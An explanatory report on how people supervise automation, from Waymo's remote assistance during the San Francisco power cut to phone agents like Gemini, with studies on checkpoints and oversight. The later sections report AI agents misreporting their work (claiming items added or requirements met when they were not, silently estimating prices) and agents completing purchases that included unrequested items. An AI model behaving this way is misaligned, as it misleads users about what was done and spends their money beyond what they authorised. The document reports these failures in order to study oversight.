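The complaint about licences is harder to judge. An agent who has never driven in America might well misread an unusual sign, but good training could prevent this. One wrong answer from an agent in Michigan doesn't show that either group is better. Waymo measures how often its agents answer correctly, so it could compare its centres, but it has not published the results.

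No company told Markey how often its cars need help. Waymo and May Mobility called this confidential business information, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them without an answer. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the number of requests alone, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that led a person to change the car's plan, which Markey had asked for.

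Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. Its cars have evidently become better at passing obstacles, but these percentages don't measure how many requests of other kinds remain.

Markey also asked for details of any crash or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often remote advice goes wrong, even though Waymo publishes enough crash data for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

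Work schedules also vary. May Mobility's assistants take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The research on attention suggests long shifts could be a problem, though answering questions as they arrive is more active work than watching a screen for a rare fault.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but at some they first asked a remote agent to confirm that they could go. According to a company statement quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), the outage created "a concentrated spike in these requests", and the backlog delayed the answers.

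Waymo gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help began to rise far above normal and agents took longer to respond. The cars waited for an answer, as instructed, some of them in the middle of junctions.

At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At a city hearing the following March, Waymo apologised for being hard to reach that evening.

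CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. A later Fast Company investigation, summarised in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, found that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line.

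Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. San Francisco would certainly have had bad traffic that evening without any robotaxis, but human drivers don't wait for permission from remote staff to cross a dark junction. CBS News also reported that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from their base. If so, extra staff could not have helped those cars, which would have had to find a safe place to park by themselves.

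Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking other taxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. This is difficult if each agent sees only one car and treats its request for help as a separate problem.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Unnecessary checks cause little trouble when a company has a few dozen cars. Waymo had more than 2,500 by the time of the power cut, and the checks, which were meant to make each car safer, helped to block the streets.

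Waymo responded with a software update that lets its cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also promised better emergency procedures. The update should reduce the number of requests to remote staff in the next power cut, but a car may occasionally proceed when it should have waited. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove that they can handle an earthquake, which would raise problems that the traffic-light update does not address.

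### How many people a fleet needs

Waymo's 70 agents served a fleet of about 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Waymo doesn't disclose this, so the request rates and answer times below are assumptions.

If a fleet has *N* cars, each car sends *r* requests an hour, and each request occupies an agent for *s* seconds, the average number of busy agents is:

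busy agents = *N* × *r* × *s* / 3,600

If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, an average of 25 agents are busy at any moment. If the cars send their requests independently, the number will usually be between about 15 and 35, so a staff of 70 would have ample spare capacity.

At six requests an hour, the same fleet needs 150 agents. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400 of the 18,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog at first grows by 160 requests a minute. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the growth slows as more cars get stuck. With these figures, the backlog would level off when about half of the fleet was waiting, with each car waiting about 11 minutes for an answer.

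Waymo's fleet has since grown to about 4,000 cars. The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. The table keeps the assumption of 30 seconds per request:

| Cars | Busy agents at one request per hour | Busy agents at six per hour | Hourly requests per car that would fully occupy 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
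| 3,000 | 25 | 150 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 33 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 167 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

Waymo can hire more agents, and it says software improvements have greatly reduced requests per mile. The load is also lower than the table shows when some cars are parked or charging. If requests took ten seconds instead of 30, the same staff could answer three times as many. But agents may answer only the types of request they are certified for, so a surge of difficult questions could overwhelm a small team while other agents had nothing to do.

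Sudden peaks in requests are harder to staff for than the average load. Suppose 1,000 cars request help in the same minute. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes, possibly in a junction. If the same 1,000 requests were spread over an hour, they would keep only about eight agents busy.

Ordinary requests for help mostly arrive independently, because a badly parked van in Phoenix has nothing to do with a closed lane in Atlanta. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. The delays then grow, because stalled cars block others, which send more requests, and agents need longer to find a way around the jam. A company that hired enough agents for the worst evening of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so it has a strong incentive to reduce the number of requests instead.

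Such an evening may not show up at all in an average response time. Cummings estimates that when a stuck Waymo car becomes a problem for city services, it takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo. That estimate and Waymo's "matter of seconds" could both be correct, because Waymo's figure covers all requests, most of them presumably routine.

### Rules and bills

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. California requires remote staff to be trained. After the power cut, its DMV said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness.

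In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would set national procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and closed roads (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). The bill would address the blocked fire engine more directly than a rule about staff numbers would.

In May, a House committee approved a transport bill that includes rules for driverless trucks. The bill would require a person on board when a truck carries certain hazardous materials, so remote staff alone would not be enough, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite that title, the full House had not yet passed the bill.

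A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set a ratio of operators to cars (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A ratio is easy to check, but the number of people a fleet needs depends on how often its cars send requests and how many do so at once. One agent for every 43 cars could be more than enough on a normal afternoon and far too few in a power cut. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for an answer, tested in a simulated emergency, would more directly address what went wrong in San Francisco.

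## How people correct and cancel ordinary phone automation

A robotaxi that stops and sends a question waits for the answer. Phone features differ in what they do when the owner doesn't respond. An autocorrected word stays changed and a locked phone stays locked, but a phone that has detected a car crash calls the emergency services.

### Undo, cancel and approve

Suppose a phone can work out from the calendar and the traffic that its owner will be late for lunch, and can text the friend who is waiting. The designer could let the phone send the text and give the owner a way to withdraw it, which is undo. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale includes the alternatives: cancel, in which the phone sends the text after ten seconds unless the owner stops it, and approve, in which it waits for a tap. Say the phone writes 100 such texts and gets five wrong:

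| | Work for the 95 correct texts | Work for the five wrong ones | If the owner never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | None | Notice the text and withdraw it before the friend reads it | All 100 go out |
| Cancel | None, but the alerts interrupt | Stop each text within ten seconds | All 100 go out |
| Approve | 95 taps | Refuse five times | None goes out |

Undo takes the least work, but the owner has to notice the mistake, and undoing a text doesn't help once a friend has read it. Cancel requires the owner to be free at a time set by the phone. Approve requires 95 taps that change nothing, and someone who has tapped the button 40 times in a row may not read the next text. An owner shouldn't be doing any of this while driving to the lunch.

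Four familiar functions use these arrangements, or in one case a fallback:

| Function | If the user does nothing | Cost of a false action | Cost of a missed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect (undo) | The new word stays | A wrong word that looks right | A typo |
| Face or fingerprint unlock (passcode as fallback) | The phone stays locked | A stranger gets in | The owner types a code |
| Crash detection (cancel) | The phone calls for help | Rescuers look for someone who is fine | An injured person gets no help |
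| Permission prompt (approve) | The app gets no access | The app collects private data | A feature doesn't work |

### Autocorrect

When a typist presses the space bar, autocorrect looks up the word in a dictionary. If the word isn't there but a similar one is, the keyboard replaces it with the similar one. A simple measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, so "tge" is one edit away from "the".

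*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) studied 150 people who each copied 30 short phrases on their own phones. The researchers replaced the phones' own autocorrect with a version that resembled older Android keyboards and logged every change. This version made 1,238 corrections, of which 93% were right. Many of the wrong ones replaced names, such as Omaha or Diane. Another turned "sholid" into "solid" when the typist wanted "should".

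Participants undid 30% of the wrong corrections immediately by backspacing. They missed or ignored another 36%, leaving about one wrong word in every 145 phrases. Repairing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average, about twice as long as participants spent fixing their own errors in a phrase. They had little reason to be careful, because they were paid a dollar to copy someone else's words, but they could check their typing against the correct phrase on the screen, while people writing their own messages have only their memory of what they meant. A wrong correction can do more harm than the original typo, because readers can work out what "tge" means but may assume that "solid" is the word the writer intended.

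It is hard to show that autocorrect saves time. If fixing a typo by hand takes 2.7 seconds and repairing a bad correction takes 5.5, a keyboard whose corrections are right 93% of the time should save about two seconds per correction. Yet Alharbi and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between phrases with and without a correction. The test statistic they print doesn't match that result, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The comparison is also slightly biased against autocorrect, because every phrase with a correction contained something the dictionary didn't recognise, while many of the others contained no error at all.

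The largest study, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), found the opposite, though only as a correlation. Among 37,370 volunteers on a typing-test website, people who used only autocorrect typed 43.4 words per minute, compared with 34.8 for people who used no typing aids. Good typists may be more willing to leave autocorrect on. In a smaller sample that matched the American population by age, sex and type of phone, the gap shrank to 3.5 words per minute and was not statistically significant. In the human data behind *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025), people typed more slowly with autocorrect on. One possible reason is that accidentally hitting the space bar in the middle of a word makes autocorrect change the unfinished word. The effect on speed is probably small and may depend on the typist.

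The row of suggested words above the keyboard offers the same kind of help, but the typist has to tap a word to accept it. In the experiment by Alharbi and colleagues, the right word appeared there 94% of the time, but words that participants picked took about two seconds longer to enter than words they typed. Part of the difference arose because people used suggestions for longer words, but looking up from the keys, reading three options and choosing one also took time. Palin and colleagues likewise found that people who relied on suggestions typed more slowly than people who used no help.

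### Face and fingerprint unlock

To unlock a phone by face, the owner looks at it, and the phone unlocks if a new scan matches a stored mathematical description of the owner's face. After five failed attempts, the phone accepts only the passcode.

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID and less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint system. With five registered fingers, the chance rises to as much as 1 in 10,000, about the chance of guessing a random four-digit code on the first try. The limit on attempts keeps these risks small. If five strangers each tried a lost phone once, the chance that one of them would unlock it is about 1 in 200,000 with Face ID and one registered face, and 1 in 2,000 with five registered fingers. A twin is much more likely than a stranger to unlock the phone. These are Apple's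 own figures, and they cover chance matches, not deliberate attempts to fool the system with a mask.

Phone makers accept far more false rejections than false matches. Google's standard for the strongest class of Android biometric sensors limits false matches to 1 in 50,000 but allows the phone to reject its owner up to 10% of the time. This is sensible because a rejected owner loses only the few seconds it takes to type a code.

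The fallback works only if the owner remembers the code. MacRumors' *Apple Shares In-Depth Security Info on Face ID in New White Paper* (2017) lists Apple's rules for Face ID, which require the passcode after a restart, after 48 hours without unlocking, or if the owner hasn't typed it for six and a half days and Face ID hasn't opened the phone in the last four hours. Most owners who sleep for more than four hours will therefore have to type the code about once a week. The rule presumably exists for security, but it also gives people the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, whereas no Level 3 car requires its owner to drive by hand every week.

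### Crash detection

Apple's Crash Detection, on by default since the iPhone 14, uses the phone's motion sensors, location and microphone to detect a severe car crash. According to Apple, the phone then sounds an alarm and shows an alert for ten seconds. The user can call for help or dismiss the alert in that time. If the user does neither, the phone starts a 30-second countdown with loud whoops, strong vibration and flashing lights. When the countdown ends, the phone calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message that gives its location.

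The design treats silence as a sign that the user may be unconscious. But a skier who falls hard and gets up again may also not respond, because the phone is in a zipped pocket. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Report on the State of 9-1-1 Services in Colorado, 2022-2023* points out that cancelling can be difficult when the device is under several layers of clothing. A dispatch supervisor in Summit County, Utah, said most people didn't realise they had called, according to KPCW's *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (2022).

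Emergency dispatchers in Colorado ski areas received many automated calls in the first winter. Summit County, which has four ski areas, received 71 in one December weekend, and none involved an emergency, The Colorado Sun reported. The county's monthly total rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The January total averages about 17 calls a day for a team of two call-takers. Pitkin County received 15 to 20 a day, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023).

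Dispatchers can't just hang up on an automatic crash call. In Summit County, Colorado, they call the phone back, and if nobody answers, a deputy asks the ski patrol to check the location. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports that Cook County, Minnesota, spent nearly 30 staff hours on 155 false calls, or about 12 minutes each. False calls also happen away from ski slopes. Livermore Fire District's *Apple's Crash Detection* describes crews searching for the source of a call and finding someone unharmed who didn't know the phone had made it.

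Trina Dummer, who ran the Colorado centre, told KUNC that the feature was "diverting essential resources away from people who need it". According to AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 crash detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers*, her counterparts in Utah asked skiers to leave it on because they would rather check on someone who is fine than miss someone who isn't. Suppose one automated call in 1,000 came from a person who would otherwise have died. At 12 minutes per call, staff would spend about 200 hours for each life saved, which seems well worth it. But the skier loses nothing from a false call, while dispatchers lose the time and another caller may have to wait.

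Apple changed the software in late 2022 and sent four employees to watch the Colorado dispatchers for a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to False Crash Detection Report* (2023). When the article was published, it was not yet clear whether the changes had reduced false calls. Summit County's total kept rising into January, but the number of people on the slopes also rises then, so the count alone is weak evidence of the software's effect.

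Apple has also lengthened the countdown between the start of the alarm and the emergency call from 20 seconds to 40, according to an earlier version of its instructions and the current one. Apple gives no reason, but the extra time helps a skier who has to take off a glove and take out a phone to cancel a false alarm. An unconscious driver waits 20 seconds longer for an ambulance that will probably take several minutes anyway. The change seems worthwhile, though it doesn't help a skier who never hears the alarm.

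### Permission prompts and habituation

When an app first requests access to the phone's location, camera or contacts, the phone shows a prompt and the app has to wait for the user's answer. If the user refuses, the app gets no access.

This default is safe, but users see the consequences of a mistake only when they wrongly refuse a request. If they refuse a map app, they find out at once because the map can't show where they are, but they may never learn that a torch app they wrongly approved has recorded their movements for a year. They therefore come to expect trouble from refusing but not from approving.

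In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and studied 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% of participants attended to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. But Android then showed a list of permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or give up the app, so they had little reason to study the list.

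In 2015, Android began asking for individual permissions while people were using an app. For *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (2017), Bram Bonné and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and asked about their choices right after they made them. Participants approved 84% of requests. They refused microphone access 23% of the time and calendar access 10% of the time, often because they didn't see why the app needed it, so at least some of them were reading the requests. They were also uncomfortable with about one in ten of their approvals, so tapping "Allow" doesn't always mean the user agrees.

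People also pay less attention to permission prompts the more often they see them. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. Most prompts look alike, most requests are harmless, and tapping "Allow" makes the prompt go away and the app work. After enough prompts, people recognise the shape of one and tap before reading it.

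In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that attention to repeated warnings fell, then partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about risky permissions. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Changing a warning's appearance makes people notice it again, but doesn't make a pointless warning useful.

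It would be unfair to call users careless for not reading every prompt. If one prompt in 500 is harmful and reading each one properly takes ten seconds, a user would have to read for about 83 minutes to catch one harmful prompt. Rare alarms in cars create a similar problem, as do approval prompts from phone agents, which may concern a payment.

Showing permission prompts less often is probably a better remedy than making them more prominent. Since Android 11, released in 2020, an app can't show the same prompt again after a user has refused it twice. Users can also grant access for a single session, and the system withdraws permissions from apps they haven't opened for a few months. Both measures limit how long a careless approval lasts, but withdrawing a permission doesn't retrieve data the app has already copied.

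## How people supervise phone agents

A permission prompt usually covers one thing an app may do, such as reading the phone's location. A phone agent needs much wider permission to read what other apps show on the screen and tap their buttons. The phone's owner then has to supervise a chain of actions, some of which can spend money.

### One order through Gemini

Google announced Gemini's screen automation in February 2026 as an early preview on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10 models. It covered food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and Korea, according to *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026).

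The first time an owner asks Gemini to, say, send milk and eggs to their mother's house, the phone asks whether Gemini may use screen automation. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that the owner can always allow it, be asked every time, or refuse. Being asked every time may protect owners less as they get used to the prompt, even though it seems the safest option.

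Gemini may then prompt the owner for missing details. For some tasks it also shows a plan, which the owner can confirm or correct by typing. If the shop has a direct connection to Gemini, Gemini uses that instead of operating the screen. Otherwise it opens the shop's app in a virtual phone, a separate screen running inside the real one. The owner can close the chat and do something else while Gemini searches for eggs.

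A notification shows the agent's progress. The owner can tap "View progress" to watch the virtual phone live, and from there use "Take control" to do a step by hand. The owner can also stop the task at any time.

Gemini hands some steps to the owner without being asked. It may pause for the owner to sign in, create an account, type a password or card number, or complete a transaction. It is also meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. In this grocery order, the address most needs checking, because the shop's app has probably stored the owner's own address. Finally, the owner places the order. If they don't, the milk and eggs may stay in the cart.

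This is how Gemini is supposed to work, but Google says the agent could tap the wrong item, add the wrong quantity, report a task as finished when it isn't, or complete a purchase without permission. The pause before payment is a strong safeguard, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

### Working in the background under close supervision

Google tells owners that monitoring their tasks is "the most important way to protect against risk". But its marketing describes Gemini dealing with the logistics "while you stay in the moment" and leaving only the final confirmation to the user (Brooks, 2026, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*).

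It is hard to supervise a phone agent closely and still save time. An owner who watches every tap can catch a wrong item as it goes into the cart, but could probably have bought the groceries in the same time. An owner who does something else meanwhile sees only the result. Before Gemini's app-control feature launched, Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reported a warning in a test version of the Google app that told users they were responsible for what Gemini did and should "supervise it closely". The article called this seemingly counterproductive for a feature meant to save people work.

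Google advises users to watch more closely when a task is important or a mistake could cause a problem. This is sensible, and for a grocery order it probably means checking the cart and the address before paying.

The feature has also expanded quickly, so owners have more kinds of task to supervise. It started in March with six apps, all for rides, meals or coffee. Google announced support for more than 40 in July, and by November a hidden list on Android phones contained 134, according to *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026). Twenty of these appeared only in a test version of Android. Gemini can operate an app only if it is on the list and has the right digital signature, so in India the agent can order from Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, but Gemini can't operate them directly yet.

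Magentic-UI is an experimental Microsoft agent that works in a web browser, not on a phone. Its user can edit the plan before work starts and take over the browser at any point, and must approve actions that the agent can't reverse. These controls closely resemble Gemini's. Magentic-UI also keeps a trace, a written record of each action with screenshots. Google's instructions describe a live view but no such record, so someone who returns to Gemini after an hour can inspect the cart but may have no way to find out how the agent filled it.

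Professional users have had longer than phone owners to work out how to supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked on the plan with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it produced. A phone owner using Gemini can do a version of each. The developers wanted oversight to be efficient and didn't expect it to be perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A shopper who assumes the cart is right because the checkout total looks plausible is taking the same shortcut.

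### The checkpoint model

The agent could pause a few times during a task for the user to check its work. This would take less time than constant watching and allow earlier checks than a single one at the end. Zhou and colleagues worked out when the agent should pause.

The research began with a study of how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. To confirm a result, people first compared it with what they wanted. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going back through the steps to find the first bad one. They corrected it by telling the agent what to change, and the agent redid the work from that point. People reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of 40 trials.

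The model adds up the time that these activities take. Let *c* be the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *k* the time to write a correction and *r* the time for the agent to redo a step. The agent gets each step right with probability *p*. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is:

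T(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*ʲ⁻ⁱ × V(*j*) + Σ *p*ᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − *p*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *k* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + V(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m*, from *i* + 1 to *j*, at which the first error could occur. V(*x*) is the expected time remaining once the user knows that everything up to step *x* is correct. It is zero at the end of the task.

The check always takes the user time *c*. If there has been no error, they carry on from step *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, they inspect each step up to *m*, write a correction, wait while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and continue from the last good step. The full model allows different times and accuracies for each step, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that minimizes the total time.

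A two-step task is small enough to work by hand. Say that confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step 4 seconds and redoing a step 20 seconds, and leave out the correction time, which the user has to spend on each error wherever the checks are. At 90% accuracy, finishing the last step takes:

V(1) = 5 + 0.1 × (4 + 20 + V(1)), so V(1) ≈ 8.2 seconds

With one check at the end, the whole task takes:

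V(0) = 5 + 0.1 × (4 + 40 + V(0)) + 0.09 × (8 + 20 + 8.2), so V(0) ≈ 14.1 seconds

With a check after each step, it takes:

V(0) = 5 + 0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1 × (4 + 20 + V(0)), so V(0) ≈ 16.4 seconds

These totals leave out the agent's first run through the two steps, which takes the same time either way. Repeating the calculation at 70% accuracy reverses the result:

| Accuracy per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
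|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.1 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| 70% | 39.6 seconds | 34.9 seconds |

At 90%, nine out of ten checks after the first step find nothing wrong. At 70%, the agent often builds a second step on a bad first one and then has to redo both. The two methods take the same time at an accuracy of about 82%. (The 39.6 seconds assumes that the user goes on checking only at the end even after finding an error in the first step. Switching to a check after each step at that point would bring it down to 38.2.)

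For longer tasks with rare errors, the model leads to a simple approximation. If the agent pauses every *n* steps, confirmation costs *c*/*n* per step. An error is on average about halfway through the stretch, so it costs about *n*/2 inspections and *n*/2 repeated steps. The total is lowest when:

*n* ≈ √(2*c* / ((1 − *p*)(*d* + *r*)))

With the same times as before, the agent should pause about every 2 steps if it gets 10% of steps wrong, every 6 if it gets 1% wrong and every 20 if it gets 0.1% wrong. When the error rate falls to a tenth, the best gap between checks becomes only about three times as long.

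The model generously assumes that checking 20 steps takes no longer than checking two and that the user never misses an error. It also accounts only for time. Replacing a wrong item in the cart takes 20 seconds, but the agent can't redo a payment to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

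### Testing the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people from a university. Participants supervised an agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with the checks the model recommended. The agents were simulated, and each followed a script with a fixed speed and a planted error, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

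Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the extra checks and 265 seconds without them, a 13.54% reduction. The reduction was largest for shopping, at about 17%, and smallest for image editing, at about 7%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the extra checks.

The benefit depended heavily on where the agent went wrong:

| Position of the error | Effect of the extra checks on total time |
|---|---|
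| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

An early check stops the agent from building on a mistake, but if the mistake comes near the end, the user has already made several checks that found nothing. Each check was 38% quicker when the user had only the latest steps to review. The model's schedule therefore had an advantage that the two-step calculation leaves out.

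The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, but by the researchers' accuracy figures, about a third of such tasks should have had none. In the shopping task, for example, the agent was supposed to get each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, which gives a 34% chance of a run without errors. Extra checks can only add time to such a run. Participants also had nothing else to do, whereas someone cooking dinner may not answer the phone for ten minutes. An agent that pauses four times could then spend 40 minutes waiting for replies.

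The success rates that Zhou and colleagues cite come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so actual agents may now be more accurate than the simulated ones. Google's list of possible mistakes includes no error rate, so an owner has no value of *p* to put in the formula. In November, Singh (2026) tried the agent on groceries, food orders and rides, and reported in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that the experience "wasn't perfect" but felt futuristic, though one reviewer's errands can't establish how reliable the agent is.

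An agent could estimate its own accuracy from its user's corrections, and pause less often as it improves. This seems promising for someone who orders from the same shop every week, but the agent would count every error the user missed as a success.

### Checks that find nothing

Experiments with real users suggest that people can spend time checking and still miss an error. The checkpoint model doesn't account for this because it represents checking only as the time it takes.

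In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the researchers' automatic checks. The researchers had explained in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

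Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking users whether they are sure would reveal very little about whether they had succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required, but much of it could not have exposed the problem in the agent's code. In one task, the code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the problem, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't realise that anything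 was wrong.

Something similar could easily happen with groceries. A shopper who only counts the items in the cart will notice a missing carton, but won't notice a carton of the wrong size unless they realize the agent might get sizes wrong.

People who knew more about programming did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. They checked about as often in both halves, but in the second they chose better tests and understood the test results more often. Phone owners rarely get this kind of feedback on the errors they miss.

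In another third of the tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues wondered whether this would make people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the very next task, but only once out of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were far harder to find than others. Participants who met the hidden defect at any point after a visible failure also did no better overall than those who met it before one (40% against 39%). It is plausible that a failure makes people alert and a single success undoes this, but testing the idea needs a larger experiment.

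People may supervise shopping differently from programming. A shopping cart is easier to read than code, but the participants were sitting at a desk with nothing else to do and a researcher nearby. Someone approving an order on a bus might check much less.

### What a record of the agent's work adds

Users might check an agent's result better if they could see how the agent arrived at it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Magentic-UI in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

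In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task, adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, succeeded in eight of nine completed attempts. In the failed attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's record, it had added three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained two. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when an agent reported choosing 4 July for a trip but the screenshot showed 9 July. An agent's description of its work is therefore weak evidence that it did the work, and the owner should check the cart itself.

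In a harder task, participants and the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so they could easily have missed an estimate in the middle of it.

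The researchers then tried shorter summaries. Participants recognised between 39% of wrong answers, with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65%, with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, they took longer with the list, and each summary was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price without showing that it read the wrong line.

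For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this with the record alone. The results were disappointing:

| | Record alone | Record with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when the user caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the user missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

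The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display made them faster, though even that is uncertain with so few people. It also made them surer of answers that were wrong. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks beside each requirement, which appeared whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't.

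The list of assumptions still seems worth having. Participants liked it, and it shows what a finished cart doesn't, such as whether the agent chose the large eggs because the owner always buys them or because they came first in the search results. The ticks are harder to defend, because they present the agent's opinion of its own work as if somebody had checked it.

### Shops that mislead the agent

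A shop can also cause an agent's errors on purpose, with designs that steer customers into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Researchers call these designs dark patterns. Common examples are a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and an extra item that the shop adds to the cart.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on websites they had built with 16 dark patterns. When a shop added an extra item to the cart, four of the six agents bought it. One of these, running on Claude 3.7, noted the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway. The agents' goal was to complete a purchase, and removing the item was an extra step nobody had asked for. These are older models, so newer agents may do better.

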